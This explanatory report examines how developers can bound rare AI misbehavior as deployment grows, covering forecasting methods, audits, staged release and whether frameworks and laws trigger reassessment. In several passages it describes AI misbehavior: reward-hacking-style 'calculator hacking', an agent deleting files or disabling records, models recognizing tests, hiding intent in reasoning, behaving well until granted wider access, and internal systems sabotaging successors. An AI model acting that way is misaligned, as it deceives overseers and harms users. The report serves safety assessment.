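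The 0.003% threshold comes from the size of the search for new misbehavior after release. The researchers sampled about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and assumed that their search would find any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. A kind that occurs in 0.00286% of responses would appear about 20 times in such a sample on average, and would appear fewer than ten times in only about one sample in 200. The assumption that the search finds everything that appears ten or more times is generous. The main evidence for it is that a search of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

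A new kind of misbehavior could occur in 0.003% of episodes, or 30,000 times in a billion, and still go undetected in a search of this size. For a known kind with its own grader, 700,000 clean responses would lower the floor to about 4 per million, which is still four times the file agent's limit at a billion tasks. The forecasts are also untested at such low rates. The rarest of the 20 categories in GPT-5.4's real traffic occurred 22 times per million responses, which is above the file agent's limit even at launch.

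### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A test request that produced no misbehavior can still contain information, because the model may have come close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues estimate for each request the probability that the model's response would misbehave. They either sample many responses to the same request or calculate the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model. They call this the *elicitation probability*, here e, and convert it to a score:

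score = −ln(−ln e)

At the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the one-in-a-million or one-in-a-billion request that only a large deployment would contain.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the riskiest of a million about 1 in 15. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have produced no harmful responses.

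The experiments tested Anthropic models from 2024 with requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the numbers of requests they tried, their forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. They had similar success with system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model) that might lead the model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

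For a budget, the total risk from all requests matters more than the riskiest request. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n responses misbehaves, which is what a company would cap for its worst class of incident. Their forecasts from 1,000 test requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average. With an error that large, a model forecast to use 5% of its budget could use all of it.

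The method was tried only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Extrapolating by the same factor from a million tests would reach a billion tasks, about what the file agent needs. But the largest simulated deployment had 500,000 requests, so these experiments don't show whether the line stays straight up to a billion.

### When the line is too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains the errors in such forecasts. Part of the error is random noise from having only a few top scores. When the line is drawn the standard way, this noise usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safer mistake. The forecast is also too high if the scores level off among the rarest requests, and too low if they climb faster than the line.

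A rare kind of request is dangerous when it occurs in real use but not in the test set. Suppose one file task in 500,000 involves an obsolete type of network drive, and the agent deletes files in half of those tasks. That causes one deletion per million tasks, which alone uses up the whole budget at a billion tasks a year. A test of 100,000 tasks has about an 18% chance of including even one such drive. If it includes none, the top scores all come from ordinary tasks, and extrapolating from them can't show how often the agent deletes files on these drives.

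Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. The second set was only about eight times as large as the first, whereas a developer would want to forecast across two or three orders of magnitude.

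Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the line fits its worst failures better, which in effect trains it to fail more predictably. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by misbehaving later in its response. A developer would need separate measurements that were not used in the training.

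### Getting more out of each test

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled response), Pernice and Aranguri use a less safe copy of the model, in which the rare behavior is common. They took a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, and a version with its tendency to refuse removed. They blended the two models' next-word predictions in different proportions to get a series of models ranging from unsafe to safe. They then measured how often the models at the unsafe end complied with a harmful request, and found that the logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend got safer. They extended the line to the original model to estimate how often it would comply.

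The saving of up to 30 times applies to a narrower task than the title suggests. Pernice and Aranguri started with harmful prompts that the model had refused 100 times in a row, and asked which would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method sorted the prompts as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. They did not show that it can put an upper bound on the misbehavior rate across everything users ask. If it could, the file company would need 100,000 tests instead of 3 million, but a safety argument can't rely on that yet. The method also requires a less safe variant and a line that stays straight, and they tested it on one small model.

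A simpler way to reduce the number of tests is to run them only on tasks where failures can happen. Suppose 2% of the file agent's tasks involve deleting anything, and the company blocks the delete command in all the others. An overall limit of 1 per million then allows 50 per million among the risky 2%, so 60,000 tests of those tasks without a failure give the same assurance as 3 million across all tasks. This works only if the block prevents every failure in the other 98%. If the agent can also destroy a file by overwriting it, those tasks are not safe and the calculation is wrong.

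### Auditing real use

After release, the company can use real tasks as tests, so it doesn't have to wonder whether its test tasks are realistic. If it thoroughly examines a random 1% of tasks, a model exactly at the limit will produce about 10 deletions a year in the sample, whether it handles 100 million tasks or a billion, because the limit falls as fast as the sample grows. Finding ten deletions would put the year's true total between roughly 480 and 1,840, which is a crude estimate but good enough to catch a model at five times its limit.

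An audit finds harm only after it has happened. If the company audits 1% of tasks, it sees its first deletion after about 100 have occurred, on average. If permanent deletions occurred at their limit of 50 a year, it would see one every two years, on average. It could do better by examining every task in which the agent ran a delete command, since ordinary logs can easily identify those tasks.

A staged release reduces the loss from a faulty update, and it can also provide evidence of whether the new version meets the limit. If the agent handles a billion tasks a year, 10% of its traffic provides 3 million tasks in about 11 days. A new version that exactly meets the limit would delete about three customers' files in that time. That loss is tolerable for files, but nobody should test an agent's effect on hospital records this way.

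Jones and colleagues also suggest applying their method to real traffic. A company would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Unlike counting deletions, this could give a warning before the first incident.

An audit depends on the quality of its logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that show when software failed but not how. Its example is a monitor in an autonomous car that can fail by braking for nothing or by not braking when it should. An assessor who used these coarse records cautiously could still make dangerously optimistic claims. For the file agent, a log should record at least whether each deletion was permanent, which version of the model made it and which tools that version had.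 If a safeguard stopped a deletion, someone also has to work out whether the deletion would have been unauthorized, because the log doesn't record what would have happened next.

### Letting past use justify the next increase

For incidents too rare to count, Bishop and colleagues ask how much longer a system that has run for some time without a mishap can operate before the chance of a first mishap passes an agreed level. This is a more modest question than how often such incidents happen.

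The calculation starts from one judgment, P, the probability that the system is free of the fault and will never cause the mishap. If it isn't free of the fault, it has some unknown rate q, and the method assumes whichever q gives the worst result. After T tasks without a mishap, the chance of getting through another kT tasks without one is at least the lowest value, over all q, of:

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

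If q were high, the system would probably have failed already. If q were tiny, it would do little harm in the next kT tasks. The worst case lies in between, and the result depends on T only through the ratio k. Bishop and colleagues calculated how sure an assessor has to be beforehand to reach a given confidence about what comes next:

| Future use, as a multiple of past use (k) | P needed for 95% confidence of no mishap | P needed for 99% |
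|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% |

Suppose the hospital agent has handled 100 million tasks without disabling a records system, and the company wants to approve the next billion, ten times its past use. To be 95% confident that the agent won't disable one during those tasks, the company must have been 93% sure before the first 100 million that it never would. The clean record adds only two percentage points. If the company instead approves another 100 million tasks before reassessing, 82% initial confidence is enough. Expanding in small steps therefore requires less initial confidence, but a very strict budget still requires near certainty from the start. To reach 99.9% confidence for just the next 100 million tasks, the company would have to start out about 99.6% sure.

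*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar argument about aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by then, while an aircraft type might make about a thousand test flights before certification, far too few to support a claim about its whole life. But certification at first needs to cover only the small number of aircraft that will fly in, say, the first six months. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet will be larger.

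Growth shortens the time that such an approval lasts. Bishop and colleagues show that with k = 5, one year without a mishap supports five more years of operation for a fleet of constant size, but only about 1.45 more years for a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles each month, because the growing fleet reaches five times its past use sooner. That period still lengthens as the fleet ages, but it wouldn't with the kind of growth that AI products have had. If use grows tenfold every three months from launch, an agent's next 2.3 months or so of use will equal five times all its past use, however long it has operated.

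A developer can reduce this effect by increasing deployment gradually. In one example, five vehicles operate for two years before production begins. Adding ten vehicles a month from then on cuts the time covered to 10 months, while adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, a single mishap invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has the fault. The method is therefore useless for the file agent's ordinary deletions, which happen every week, but standard counting works for those. Second, a high P is hard to justify for a system built on machine learning. Bishop and colleagues consider it plausible mainly for simple systems, such as a safety monitor that brakes for obstacles. For more complex systems, they suggest starting from confidence in a very low mishap rate instead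 of zero. For the hospital agent, the best grounds for a high P would probably be a separate, simple lock on the records system, not the model's good behavior.

### New users

All these methods can fail if the model's users change, as they usually do during rapid growth. Suppose the file agent deletes files 0.5 times per million tasks for its existing customers, but 5 times per million for accountants, who keep thousands of similarly named files. If accountants come to submit 20% of tasks, the average rises to 1.4 per million. A test set drawn from the old customers' tasks would still give a rate of about 0.5, below a limit of 1 per million.

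OpenAI's researchers measured how much such changes affected their forecasts. If the simulation had reproduced real conditions perfectly, predicting GPT-5.4's rates from conversations with GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of at most about 2.5. For the typical category, the rate changed more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that. The researchers recommend using the most recent traffic and caution that their results don't cover sudden changes in what a model can do.

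Replacing recent private data with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who have no access to private data, and it suggests that data from an old mix of users is much better than none.

Schwarzer and Niekum used a password game to study changes in the mix of requests, which Jones and colleagues didn't examine. The squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the test prompts came only from the mildest kind of attack.

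Evidence from past operation also loses much of its value when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an autonomous car that has driven safely through a winter and now faces summer. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 safe winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The ratio depends on the assumptions, and adding more winter driving eventually stops helping. At the same ratio, a million clean tasks from the file company's old customers would count as perhaps 120,000 from new ones. This would hold only if the company had good reason to think that the new customers' files were no harder to handle, which it would not have for the accountants.

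Auditing real use is the best way to test a model as new users arrive, provided that the company samples enough tasks from each new group to detect a difference in the misbehavior rate. An audit of 1% of all tasks may include very few from a group that joined last week.

### New tools

A realistic test of an agent needs realistic tools, which can be harder to provide than realistic requests. In OpenAI's chat forecasts, the largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. One example was the error on calculator hacking, which involves a browser. The researchers suspect they generated responses with different software from what serves users, and say they have since fixed this.

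Agents raise a more basic problem. OpenAI's researchers point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. They instead had another model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given Codex. The imitation improved greatly when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services. When a model was asked to pick the real session over a simulated one, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The file company could likewise keep a snapshot of a customer's drive, with permission, and run the new version on the copy.

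A new tool can also make earlier evidence irrelevant. If the company gives its agent the power to empty the recycle bin, a deletion that customers used to undo in seconds becomes permanent. The company can't tell how often that will happen from tasks completed before the change, however many were safe. Bishop and colleagues' method assumes that the system and its use stay the same. They note that it could still work with frequent updates, but only if the developer can show that no update makes the system less safe. When it adds a tool, the company would do better to restart the count and begin with a small release.

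### Models that recognize a test

A clean test result is weak evidence if the model behaved well because it recognized the test. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own sessions as real use or evaluation. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of sessions from traditional evaluations as evaluations, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In 27% of cases from scheming tests, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in simulation.

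A model that can recognize a test may not act differently in one, but if it does, the rule of three can't correct for the difference. Three million clean tests that the model recognized would tightly bound its misbehavior rate only in tests it can recognize. Extrapolating from the riskiest requests has the same weakness, since the scores are also based on how the model responds to test requests. Simulated deployment is much less vulnerable to this problem, at least in chat. With agents, a badly imitated tool could reveal that the model is being tested.

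Audits of real use and records of past operation largely avoid the problem, because the tasks are real. Both still depend on someone recognizing misbehavior. OpenAI's graders read the model's private reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, but the researchers warn that future models may reason in ways that are harder to read or learn to hide their intent. Relying on past operation also means assuming that the rate of misbehavior stays constant. A model that behaved well only until it had wider access would build a perfect record during a cautious rollout, which the company would then use to justify giving it that access.

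## What current frameworks and laws treat as grounds for reassessment

A developer tests a model for the use it expects, so it needs a trigger for reassessing the model if use grows far beyond that. The safety frameworks of the large AI developers, and the laws that now apply to those developers, mostly require a new assessment when a model becomes more capable, when it gets new features or when a set time has passed. None of the main frameworks or laws sets a level of use at which a developer must reassess a model. A few contain wording that could be interpreted to cover rapid growth.

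Most of these texts are about much worse harm than deleted files. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It closely tracks only risks whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so the invented file agent would never qualify, however many files it deleted. The example still shows how each kind of trigger would respond to growth.

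### What a model can do

Developers' frameworks rely mainly on *capability thresholds*. These are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These thresholds don't depend on deployment volume, so a model that is below one with a thousand users is still below it with a billion.

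Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, added an earlier warning that is also based on capability. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new Tracked Capability Levels trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches a Critical Capability Level. The previous version, from September 2025, called for a further assessment of a deployed model's later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. An unchanged model would not meet that condition even if its use grew a hundredfold.

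Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets similar conditions for what it calls off-cycle updates. Anthropic will publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It will also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either from high-stakes misalignment or from automating research. Because the condition for internal models refers to risk, a large increase in internal use could conceivably meet it. Growth in the number of customers for models already on sale meets neither condition.

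Anthropic's policy used to have a numerical growth trigger, but it measured growth in training rather than use. From October 2024, the policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the initial training. The current policy has no such multiple, but the old one still shows that a developer can write a growth factor into a safety framework. A fourfold increase in tasks would also be easier to measure than a fourfold increase in effective compute.

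Some arguments that frameworks ask for also leave out the number of users. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers argue strongly that individual users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This standard doesn't limit the total risk across all users. Suppose access to a model raises each user's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by one in ten billion, an insignificant increase for any one user. With 100 million users, the expected number of extra catastrophes is 0.01 a year, and with a billion it is 0.1. These figures are invented, and the number of would-be attackers may not grow in proportion to the number of ordinary users.

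### When the next report is due

Reassessment on a fixed schedule eventually accounts for growth in deployment, whatever caused it. Anthropic promises a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering every model it has publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The company confirmed this schedule in October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and said it was also trying to publish separate reports on model behavior more often.

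The policy requires each Risk Report to cover any considerations material to the analysis. These could include a large increase in use, but the policy doesn't require reports to give the number of users, conversations or tasks. When it introduced the reports, Anthropic (2026) said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", and a risk figure that left out volume would be hard to interpret. Williams and Freund consider the reports valuable but point out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Any volume figures would probably have the same weakness, since outsiders have few ways to count a company's traffic.

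The difference between three and six months matters a lot when use grows quickly. Suppose the file agent starts at a pace of 100 million tasks a year, its use grows tenfold every three months, and it deletes files 4 times per million tasks. It would use up the year's budget of 1,000 deletions in about 18 weeks. A report at three months, after about 390 deletions, would come in time to protect the budget, but a report at six months would come after about 4,300. If use instead grew 50% in 11 months, as in OpenAI's total user figures, the agent's pace would rise only to about 125 million tasks a year in six months, and either schedule would be soon enough.

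Frequent assessments can be less thorough, however. Anthropic's original policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late because its teams wanted more time to draw out the model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the three-month schedule had made teams prioritize frequency over thoroughness. Checking deployment volume would take far less work than a full capability evaluation, so a company could do it weekly without repeating the rest of the assessment.

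California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to review its published safety framework at least once a year. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The yearly review covers the developer's methods, so the developer could complete it without reassessing any particular model.

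The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears to let a developer skip a scheduled update to a model's safety report even if the model has ten times as many users as before, provided nothing else about it has changed. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must send the EU's AI Office a *Model Report* before it puts a model with systemic risk on the market, and must update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and *affordances* (such as the tools it can use) haven't changed.

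### Heavy use without a number

Anthropic's policy comes closest to naming use as a trigger in its table of industry-wide recommendations. The first column is headed "Capability or usage threshold", but only one of the four rows makes heavy use a condition. That row covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The policy does not quantify "highly relied on".

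A developer whose systems meet this description should make a strong argument that those systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic says the argument can be fairly simple at first and rest mostly on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to draw on some combination of restrictions on internal access, code review, monitoring and evidence about the models' tendencies. For this row, the company itself plans to describe its models, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports.

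Anthropic expects the row to apply first to systems used extensively inside major AI companies, where they could manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence about their own safety. "Highly relied on" therefore seems to mean something different from a large N, since a model that runs a few hundred important training jobs could be more dangerous than one that answers a billion questions about cooking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, accordingly assesses internal and external use separately. For the kinds of misalignment it considers, it judges catastrophic harm from external use to be unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

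OpenAI, California and Google DeepMind all have rules that refer to "large-scale" or "extensive" internal use, but none of the texts sets a number for either term. OpenAI requires safeguards against a model's own misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" if the model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review their risk assessments and safeguards before they deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

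One argument for leaving the number out is that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, and a company could stay just under it by changing how it counts. Ten agents with access to model weights may also matter more than ten thousand without it. But internal use usually grows gradually, a team at a time. If no number is set, a company could go from 50 agents to 50,000 without anyone having to decide that use had become large-scale, and an outside auditor would find it hard to say when they should have.

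### When an approval no longer applies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has broader wording that might cover growth in customers' use. It applies to a "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the model's earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. Growth is not among them, although the list is not exhaustive. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers unclear cases.

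OpenAI's Capabilities Reports describe what a model can do, which is the same at any volume, but its Safeguards Reports explain why the protections are sufficient, which can depend heavily on volume. One argument that OpenAI allows in a Safeguards Report is that automated systems and human reviewers will catch malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". Suppose automated monitoring flags one conversation in 10,000 and reviewers can examine 1,000 a day. They can keep up at 10 million conversations a day, but at 100 million, 10,000 are flagged daily and the backlog grows by 9,000 a day. The argument for releasing the model then no longer holds, even though the model and its features haven't changed.

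On a fair reading of OpenAI's wording, growth of this kind should reopen the Safeguards Report. OpenAI also says in the framework that it will review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, and a growing backlog would be such evidence. By then, though, the reviewers would already be missing cases. If OpenAI stated the volume at which review capacity would run out, it would have time to hire people or improve the filter.

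OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides a place to record such a number. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to address its legal obligations in California and the EU, separately from the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) said remained the foundation of its approach. The new document says that the company considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether to accept a risk. For each model, the company records why the risks are acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification "may no longer hold". In a similar record, the file company could state that its approval lapses at 250 million tasks a year. OpenAI's document doesn't say whether any of the conditions it records concern volume.

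This practice probably comes from the European code, which asks for the same list of conditions. The code requires the developer to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. Its examples include changes in the model's capabilities or tools, material changes in how the model is used or integrated into other AI systems, serious incidents, near misses, and new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment more narrowly, as covering material changes in capability and new integrations that raise risk.

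Whether a tenfold increase counts as a material change in use is debatable. The code lists the numbers of business users and end users among the sources of systemic risk that developers should consider, so it is hard to argue that volume is irrelevant. A developer could still say that "use" means what people do with the model, so ten times as many people doing the same things is no change. The best reading is probably that growth requires an update if the original justification depended on volume. But if the developer never stated the volume it assumed, it is hard to show that growth has undermined the justification.

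The code also requires developers to run simpler evaluations between full assessments, at trigger points they choose themselves. It suggests defining these points by time, computing power, stage of development, user access or affordances. "User access" may refer more to which groups can use a model than to how many people do, but the code would still allow a developer to set a trigger point at every doubling of its users.

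### A rate that stays fixed

xAI, the developer of Grok, has set actual rates. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 made it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. METR notes that xAI and the coding company Magic put much more weight on quantitative benchmarks than most other developers do.

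An auditor can check a model against these limits more easily than against "highly relied on". But the limits don't change as use grows, which makes them the k = 0 case in the family of limits described earlier. To calculate the expected number of incidents from the rate for restricted queries, xAI would also need to know how many such queries its users send.

### Counting users to decide who is regulated

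Several laws set thresholds for usage or size, but mainly to decide which companies or models to regulate. A developer that is already covered can grow much larger without any further legal effect.

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, including evaluating the models, reducing their risks and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the act gives no figure.

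These criteria matter mostly for smaller models that become popular. The most capable models exceed the computing threshold before they have any customers, so their reach doesn't affect their status. For a smaller model, the number of business users is one of several factors the Commission weighs, so reaching 10,000 doesn't automatically lead to designation. If the Commission designates the model, the developer must assess its systemic risks, perhaps for the first time. Going from 10,000 business users to a million has no separate consequence.

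The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, comes closer to a usage trigger. Its strictest rules apply to services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Once the Commission designates such a service, the company must assess its systemic risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Growth past 45 million can lead to an assessment, but only once. After that, set dates and new features trigger reassessment, much as they do in the developers' own frameworks.

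A chatbot can pass such a threshold quickly. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 11.2 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. The Commission then began assessing whether to designate it. It is less clear how the Digital Services Act applies to the rest of ChatGPT. The law was written for services that carry other people's content or search the web for it, and a chatbot that composes its own answers doesn't fit easily into either group. A count limited to search could leave out much of a chatbot's use.

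The law's counting method also delays the trigger, because companies report their average number of users over six months and have to publish it only every six months. For a service that grows tenfold every three months, that average is less than a third of the latest month's users. This matters little for a law meant to identify large, established platforms, but a company that used the same average to track a risk budget would learn of its growth far too late.

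SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Revenue tends to rise with use, but only loosely, since a company can have hundreds of millions of free users or a few customers who pay a great deal. A covered developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each developer decides which modifications are substantial and must explain how it does so. A developer does not have to publish a new report when an unmodified model gains customers.

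The law's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what could count as growing harm. OpenAI restates it as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. A thousand separate incidents with one death each would not meet this definition, even if the same fault in one model caused them all. Wider use can raise the chance of one large disaster, which the definition covers, but the law has no threshold for the total harm from smaller incidents.

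New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It too applies to large developers with revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Faster reporting would help a regulator notice a problem that grows with use, if individual incidents were serious enough to report.

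### The texts compared

In the table, "none" means the text gives no figure for the trigger. The three rows marked "coverage" contain numbers that determine who is regulated, and the other rows concern the assessment or release of a model.

| Text | Trigger | Unit | Number | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Time since the last report | Months | 3 to 6 | New report on all publicly deployed models |
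| Anthropic, off-cycle updates | More capable public model, or riskier internal one | Capability or risk | None | Separate analysis of that model |
| Anthropic, industry recommendations | "Highly relied on" systems with sensitive access and some capacity for subterfuge | Reliance, access and capability | None | Strong argument that sabotage will not occur |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Significant change in deployment conditions | Judgment | None | New assessment if earlier reports no longer apply |
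| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability | Scale of internal use | None | Safeguards against misalignment |
| Google DeepMind | Model reaches a tracked or critical level | Capability | None | Assessment and mitigation |
| xAI, August 2025 | Result on behavior tests | Share of responses | Below 1 in 20 for restricted queries, below 1 in 2 for dishonesty | Condition for deployment |
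| EU Code of Practice | Justification materially undermined, for instance by a change in use | Judgment | None | Updated Model Report |
| EU Code of Practice | Time since the last report, for the most capable models | Months | 6 | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Annex XIII (coverage) | Reach in the EU | Registered business users | 10,000 | Presumed high market impact, and possible designation |
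| Digital Services Act | Reach in the EU | Average monthly users | 45 million | Designation, then yearly risk assessments |
| SB 53 (coverage) | Size of a frontier developer | Revenue in the previous year | Over $500 million | Published framework with yearly review |
| SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Judgment | None | Transparency report |
| RAISE Act (coverage) | Size of a frontier developer | Yearly revenue | Over $500 million | Published framework and incident reports within 72 hours |

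## Writing a trigger based on use, and acting on it

A rule triggered only by a serious incident would miss the file agent's growth, because no single deletion is serious enough. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten AI incidents to look for this kind of gap. Their scheme sorts incidents by whether they need an international response, an alert or neither. An assessor works through eight criteria in order, starting with whether AI helped cause the harm and whether the incident is within the scheme's scope. Under the third, a few kinds of incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, go straight to escalation even if no harm has followed. Under the fourth, the assessor judges an incident together with any earlier ones that share its root cause. The rest cover the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

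Of the ten incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Gomez and colleagues also changed details of each incident, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. The scheme worked reliably on sudden, severe incidents, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. It had more trouble with harm that builds up gradually. Grok's sexualized images and the signs of mental health crises among ChatGPT users led to escalation only because the fourth criterion let the assessors add small cases together. California's SB 53 has no such provision. The EU AI Act mentions harm that spreads at scale but gives no method for detecting it.

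Even after this grouping, the severity scale fitted both cases badly. By its written descriptions, neither case reached level 4, "severe", in any one category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining categories, so the escalation seems to have depended on the assessors' judgment that the total harm was severe. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently, and that ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI risk. The test therefore can't show how often incident-by-incident rules miss harm of this kind.

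Some harms also have no clear beginning or end. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have some in crisis every day, in many countries, so a criterion based on whether harm is present will always be met. For these cases, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance monitoring, in which developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and only then set the levels that require a report. The order matters because developers currently measure different things. OpenAI counts signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking, while Anthropic has measured how often conversations risk disempowering users, so nobody can add their figures together.

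Without an agreed baseline, each developer sets its own, and a baseline that moves can hide steady growth. Suppose an alarm compares each month with the one before and tolerates a 10% rise. A harm that grows by 5% a month would never set off the alarm, but after a year it would be about 80% larger. A fixed limit on the yearly total avoids this problem.

### A falling share in Europe's financial rules

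Gomez and colleagues cite the EU's rules for financial companies as a working example of grouping. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) requires a bank to treat several small computer failures as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, at least two happened within six months, and together they meet the criteria for a major incident. Banks must check for such groups every month.

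An incident meets one of those criteria if it affects more than 10% of the clients who use a service, or more than 100,000 of them. The percentage keeps the rule proportionate for small companies. The European Commission added the fixed number mainly for large companies, where an incident could affect many clients and still stay under 10%.

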